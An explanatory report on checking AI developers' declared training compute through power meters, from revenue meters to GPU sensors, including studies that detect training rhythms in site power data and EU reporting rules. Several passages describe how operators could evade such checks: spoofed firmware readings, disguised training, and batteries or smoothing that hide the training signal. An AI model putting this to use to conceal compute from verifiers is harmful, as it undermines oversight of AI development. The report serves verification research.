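|---|---|---|
| 31 percent | 179 million | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 111 million | 62 percent |
| 70 percent | 79 million | 44 percent |

If the run really occupied the whole cluster at 31 percent utilization, an outsider who assumed 50 percent would find 68 million GPU-hours unexplained, even though the operator had declared everything. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilization, because a low assumption could overstate the hours the declared work needed. But honest operators with inefficient software may then be unable to account for all their chips.

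They suggest basing the assumption on what developers have achieved with similar models and clusters, and giving operators technical help to reach it. They note that about 50 percent utilization is already common in training, so even perfect software could only double the output. This limits the error in the assumption for an efficient operator. The error could still be very large for other work, where utilization can fall below 1 percent.

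For this method, Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with a meter on the PDU connected to each server. The meter only has to show whether the server was running, so a 5 percent error hardly matters. The result depends much more on the assumed utilization, which the meter does not measure.

The second method uses the power reading directly, so it needs a value for the energy per operation. If the GPUs in Meta's cluster used 172 GWh, and each operation took between 0.48 and 0.96 pJ, the same factor of two as for FP16 on the A100, the cluster would have performed between 6.5 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 hardware operations. The declared 5 × 10^26 model operations would account for between 39 and 77 percent of them.

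Recomputation accounts for some of the rest. If the outsider allows 1.3 hardware operations for each model operation, the declared run explains between 50 and 101 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that the strictest rule, allowing no recomputation, would make training substantially less efficient, but it would not affect answering users' requests, which normally involves no recomputation.

Scher and Thiergart think it may be possible to model the relationship between power and operations accurately for a particular workload. The A100 results suggest that an outsider would need to know a lot about that workload, including the data and the clock speed. The third method avoids converting energy to operations, but it requires a detailed record of power over time. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to identify what chips are doing from power readings if the operator is trying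 to mislead the outsider.

### Comparing the layers

Baker and colleagues write that with a meter on each AI chip, one "only" needs to know the chip's energy efficiency. Meta's planning figures and the A100 results show how much uncertainty that leaves.

The GPUs' share of a grid reading is uncertain because the reading also includes other equipment in the racks and elsewhere on the site. If the GPUs use 62 to 70 percent of the power in racks that draw 49.2 kW each, they use 70 to 80 MW in total, or 42 to 53 percent of a grid reading of 150 to 168 MW. An outsider without Meta's planning figures would have a wider range. For a rack reading, only the 62 to 70 percent range remains, and a GPU reading requires no subtraction.

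Metering closer to the chip therefore reduces the uncertainty about the GPUs' share, but the meter error is often larger there. A better meter at the same point would reduce that error. Neither step changes the uncertainty in the energy per operation, which depends on the work the chip is doing.

The last column of the table combines all three uncertainties by dividing the highest possible number of operations by the lowest. It assumes that each meter's error is common to the whole cluster, that switchboard meters are accurate to about 1 percent and panel meters to about 3 percent, and that the A100's FP16 range applies to the GB200. The ratio is 2.6 for the revenue meter and would be 2.0 with a perfect meter on every GPU. If the outsider did not know the number format, every ratio would be about 12 times larger.

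| Layer | Meter error | GPU share of the metered energy | Energy per operation, FP16 | Highest ÷ lowest number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue meter | About 0.5 percent | 42 to 53 percent | Varies by a factor of 2 | 2.6 |
| Main switchboards | About 1 percent | 42 to 53 percent | Varies by a factor of 2 | 2.6 |
| Power panels that feed only GPU and cooling racks | About 3 percent | 60 to 68 percent | Varies by a factor of 2 | 2.4 |
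| Rack PDUs | 1 percent, as claimed by manufacturers | 62 to 70 percent | Varies by a factor of 2 | 2.3 |
| PSUs | 3 percent, as permitted by the Open Rack specification | 62 to 70 percent | Varies by a factor of 2 | 2.4 |
| GPU board sensors | About 5 percent | 100 percent | Varies by a factor of 2 | 2.2 |

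## Which readings can an outside verifier rely on, and what would a faster meter add?

The comparison of layers assumed that every meter reports the value it measured. A verifier, the outside party that checks an operator's statements, also has to consider who could have changed that value. Readings taken closer to the chip are more detailed, but the operator has more control over them.

### Who controls each reading

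The utility normally owns, tests and reads the revenue meter. It loses money if the meter reads low, and its customer loses money if the meter reads high, so both have a reason to look for errors. This check is weaker in an agreement between countries, because a government may own or regulate the utility and also back the data center's operator. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that a country could instead obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices.

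Operators own the meters on the switchgear, panels and racks. A verifier who received Meta's rack data, for example, would depend on the company's sensors, logs and corrections to the PSU readings.

GPU readings also pass through the chip's firmware and driver, on machines the operator runs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that this software could report values the sensor never measured. A verifier could trust the readings only if the path from the sensor resisted tampering and the firmware could prove that nobody had modified it. Kimpson and colleagues write that neither safeguard exists yet.

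Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough to provide such proof. Most manufacturers don't reserve a separate, simple region of the chip for security functions, and companies including Apple and NVIDIA have had failures in the feature that lets a chip start only with approved software. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

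Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explores how to estimate how busy a GPU is without trusted sensors. The verifier would give the GPU calculations to perform and base the estimate on its speed and memory behavior. Kimpson and colleagues object that such tests still run on the operator's own hardware.

Over 90 days, a revenue meter that stores 15-minute totals produces 8,640 values for Meta's whole site. Logging every GPU's energy counter once a minute over the same period would produce nearly 11 billion. Those values would be enough to show which GPUs ran and when, but they would all come from the operator.

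A verifier could compare the operator's detailed readings with the revenue meter's total, but this is a weak check. In Meta's planning figures, the GPUs use 172 of the site's 324 GWh, or 53 percent. If the operator underreported GPU energy by a tenth, the reported share would be 48 percent, still within the 42 to 53 percent that the planning figures allow.

### Separate sensors under the verifier's control

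Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers install sensors of their own, separate from the chips, to measure power and other physical quantities such as temperature. Computers that both parties trust would then compare the measurements with the operator's declarations. Existing data centers could add the sensors without replacing their chips.

At Meta's site, 60 sensors would cover the main switchboards and about 2,300 would cover the GPU racks. Metering every GPU would take 83,000 sensors and might require redesigned servers. The extra sensors would improve the estimate of compute only modestly, because most of the uncertainty is in the energy used per operation.

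The operator would have to trust the sensors too, since a hostile government could design them for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design, and that operators take apart a random sample. The sensors would have no internet connection, and verifiers would put them in enclosures that reveal tampering. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

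Baker and colleagues suggest checking the meter readings against the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output to help inspectors rule out unmetered supply. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so at a 150 MW site, a heat estimate accurate to 5 percent would reveal an unmetered supply larger than about 7.5 MW.

Power sensors can't show that the declared work ran. Baker and colleagues would check this separately by rerunning random samples of the work on trusted computers. Sensors at known sites also can't reveal a data center that the operator never declared.

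### Unsolved problems and objections

Baker and colleagues list four main problems that researchers have yet to solve before verifiers can rely on these sensors:

- Tests for code and data that an operator has designed to mislead a verifier who runs part of the work again
- A way to predict the best achievable utilization and the power pattern from a description of the work and the cluster
- Suitable sensors, whether new designs or existing products
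- Tamper-proof enclosures for servers

They expect that operators could probably get around the sensors until these problems are much closer to being solved. Even then, they think the method suits rules under which a small amount of undeclared compute does little harm. That condition becomes harder to meet as developers need less compute to reach a given level of AI capability.

The A100 measurements in a study Baker co-wrote showed how hard the prediction problem is. Wasil and colleagues had already warned that coarse energy readings may reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful that a verifier could recognize the kind of work from power readings if the operator grants temporary access to its code, which would give the verifier correctly labeled examples.

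*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden data centers, and four include devices outside the chips to check what declared data centers are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is unclear whether such devices can cover every case. Where monitoring leaves doubt, they would have the operator switch off the chips, with continuous checks that the chips stay off.

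A power meter works well for that last check because even idle GPUs would draw several megawatts at a site like Meta's. A reading near zero would therefore mean that nearly all of them were off, and the verifier would not need to know the energy per operation.

### What fast readings show about the kind of work

Ardestani and colleagues report that the regular power swings of synchronous training add up to large fluctuations across a whole data center. Inference servers handle a constantly changing mix of user requests, so their combined power varies much less regularly.

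A meter fast enough to record how power draw differs between kinds of work could show which kind is running, as well as how much energy it uses. That could be enough to check some declarations. If an operator declared only inference, evidence of a large training run would contradict the declaration, however many operations the run involved.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the idea on one H200, a data center GPU related to the H100. They clamped a current probe around its power cable and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, at 10 million readings a second. A program trained on some of the recordings sorted the others into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in the recordings it was trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the GPU updates the model's parameters, probably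 because memory speed limits this step.

The probe responds only to changes in current that repeat at least about 34 times a second. It can't measure steady current, so it can't show total energy use. The result also comes from a single GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp note that a verifier would need physical access to the hardware and would probably need to be on site continuously.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the GPUs' own sensors instead. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the readings arrived once a second, and the method identified the type of work from them with an average accuracy of 98.2 percent. It needs no extra equipment, but the verifier has to trust the operator's software.

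### Detecting training with one meter for a whole site

A probe on every GPU would be impractical at a large site. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a single meter that measures a whole data center. One large job used 90 percent of the simulated site's computing power, and eight smaller jobs shared the rest, either training models or fine-tuning them (adapting models already trained). They compared sites where the large job was training with sites where it was inference.

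Each simulated training step lasts about 0.7 to 2 seconds. The GPUs compute for 55 to 80 percent of the step, then exchange results while drawing about 30 percent less power. The length of each step varies at random, and the average length can also drift, as it does in real clusters. The simulated inference job averages about half its peak power and fluctuates strongly, but without a steady rhythm.

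The detector splits a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly power fluctuates in each piece at frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. It then uses Viterbi tracking, a technique from sonar and searches for gravitational waves, to look for a frequency that stands out in piece after piece, even if it shifts gradually. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly report training in 1 percent of the inference records.

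With 20 readings a second, the detector found at least 96 percent of the training runs, even when their rhythm drifted widely. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency found 98 percent when there was no drift, but only 23 percent when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

The detector needs a fast meter:

| Meter setting | Training records detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly all |
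| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33 percent |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94 percent |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32 percent |

A meter has to take at least two readings per cycle to record the cycle's frequency correctly, so one reading a second is too slow for steps that last about a second. One-second averages also miss these steps, because each average covers a complete step and comes out nearly the same. At two readings a second, the fastest steps appear in the record at the wrong frequency, but the detector can still find them there. Some meters filter out changes that are too fast for them to record, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to capture the fastest steps.

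Accuracy matters much less than reporting speed. A constant percentage error would hardly affect the result, because the detector compares frequencies within the same record. Random noise of about 0.5 percent of the average reading also made little difference, because the power of the simulated jobs fluctuated far more. A sensor with a 5 percent error could therefore work if it reported several times a second, while a class 0.1S revenue meter that stores 15-minute totals would be useless for this purpose.

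Many existing records are too slow, including Meta's PSU log and the rack readings from EPFL's Kuma cluster. The H100's instantaneous reading updates often enough, but it is available only through the operator's software. The high-speed monitors that the utility Evergy has begun to require at large customers' sites might be fast enough, and if the utility controlled them, a verifier could get readings that did not depend on the operator.

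A day contains 288 five-minute records, so testing each one at a 1 percent false-alarm rate would set off about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive records. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test gave three false alarms in total.

The detector finds regular rhythms, which can come from large batches of offline inference as well as from training. The researchers also found that power management on a real A100 produced a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. A verifier could learn to recognize such rhythms at each site, but would need access to the equipment there.

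The rhythm alone also doesn't show how large a training run is. If an agreement allowed small runs, the verifier would need the energy total to judge whether a run was too big, and that total gives only a loose bound on the number of operations. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators trying to disguise training, and found that most attempts failed and the most effective ones required much more compute.

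### How much the result depends on simulation

All the power records in Kimpson and colleagues' study of site meters are synthetic. They took their model of training from earlier research on grid stability, where the settings were based on published measurements of GPUs and data centers. The simulated loads in that research looked similar to public records, but they could not be tested numerically because companies keep site-level measurements private.

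The inference model has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues built it from published descriptions of how inference servers schedule requests and have not compared it with measured power. If real inference has a more regular rhythm than the model, the detector would give more false alarms than the simulations suggest. A verifier could reduce this risk by setting the detector's threshold from a site's own records, provided some of them came from periods without training.

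Experiments on one GPU can't replace a test at a real site. When the researchers trained a model on a single A100, the GPU's power draw varied with the training rhythm by only a few watts out of about 370, because a lone GPU doesn't stop to exchange results with others. They plan to measure a multi-GPU training run with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

| Study | Where power is read | Who controls the reading | Readings per second | Result | Evidence |
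|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the GPU | Operator | 1 | 98.2 percent average accuracy | Recorded telemetry |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | GPU power cable | Verifier | 10 million | 97 percent accuracy | Recordings from one H200 |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Whole site | Verifier | 2 or more | At least 96 percent of training detected, with 1 percent false alarms | Simulation |

### Smoothing for the grid removes the signal

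Grid operators want data centers to reduce the power swings that the detector relies on. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's dummy calculations completely removed the training pulses from the power record of a very large cluster, while slowing training by less than 3 percent. A data center could therefore train a large model without producing a detectable rhythm, even if its operator wasn't trying to hide the training.

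In the simulations, smoothing equipment that halved the power swings near the training frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Equipment that removed 90 percent or more of the swings cut the rate to between 45 and 63 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate batteries large enough to flatten the load entirely. Such batteries would discharge while the GPUs compute and recharge while they exchange results, so a meter on the grid side would record steady power. The verifier could place a second meter between the batteries and the GPUs, or on the batteries themselves, since their charging would follow the training rhythm. If the batteries were inside the racks, the verifier's meters would have to be there too. Moving the meter would not help with Meta's software, which keeps the power of the GPUs themselves steady.

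### What reporting rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include the computing resources used in training and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". The annex does not specify where to measure this energy. For a training run that occupied Meta's whole site for 90 days, the developer could report 324 GWh from the revenue meter or 172 GWh from the GPUs.

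If the energy consumption is unknown, the annex lets developers base the figure on the computing resources used. An energy figure calculated this way can't be used to check declared compute, because it comes from the same declaration. The Act also allows the European Commission to set measurement methods in later legislation.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in 2025, includes a documentation form with a field for training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. Developers must also describe how they arrived at the number. They could name the meter there, but the form does not specify which one to use. Rounding to two significant figures can change a number by up to 5 percent, about ten times the combined error of a revenue meter and its transformers.

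US Executive Order 14110 did not require any power readings while it was in force. It set one threshold for training compute and another for computing clusters, based on the clusters' theoretical peak speed.

A 2024 EU regulation on data centers is more specific about where to measure. Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report the annual energy use of the whole site and of the computing equipment. They normally measure the computing equipment's use at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). These totals cover all the work at a site, so they do not show how much energy went into training a particular model.
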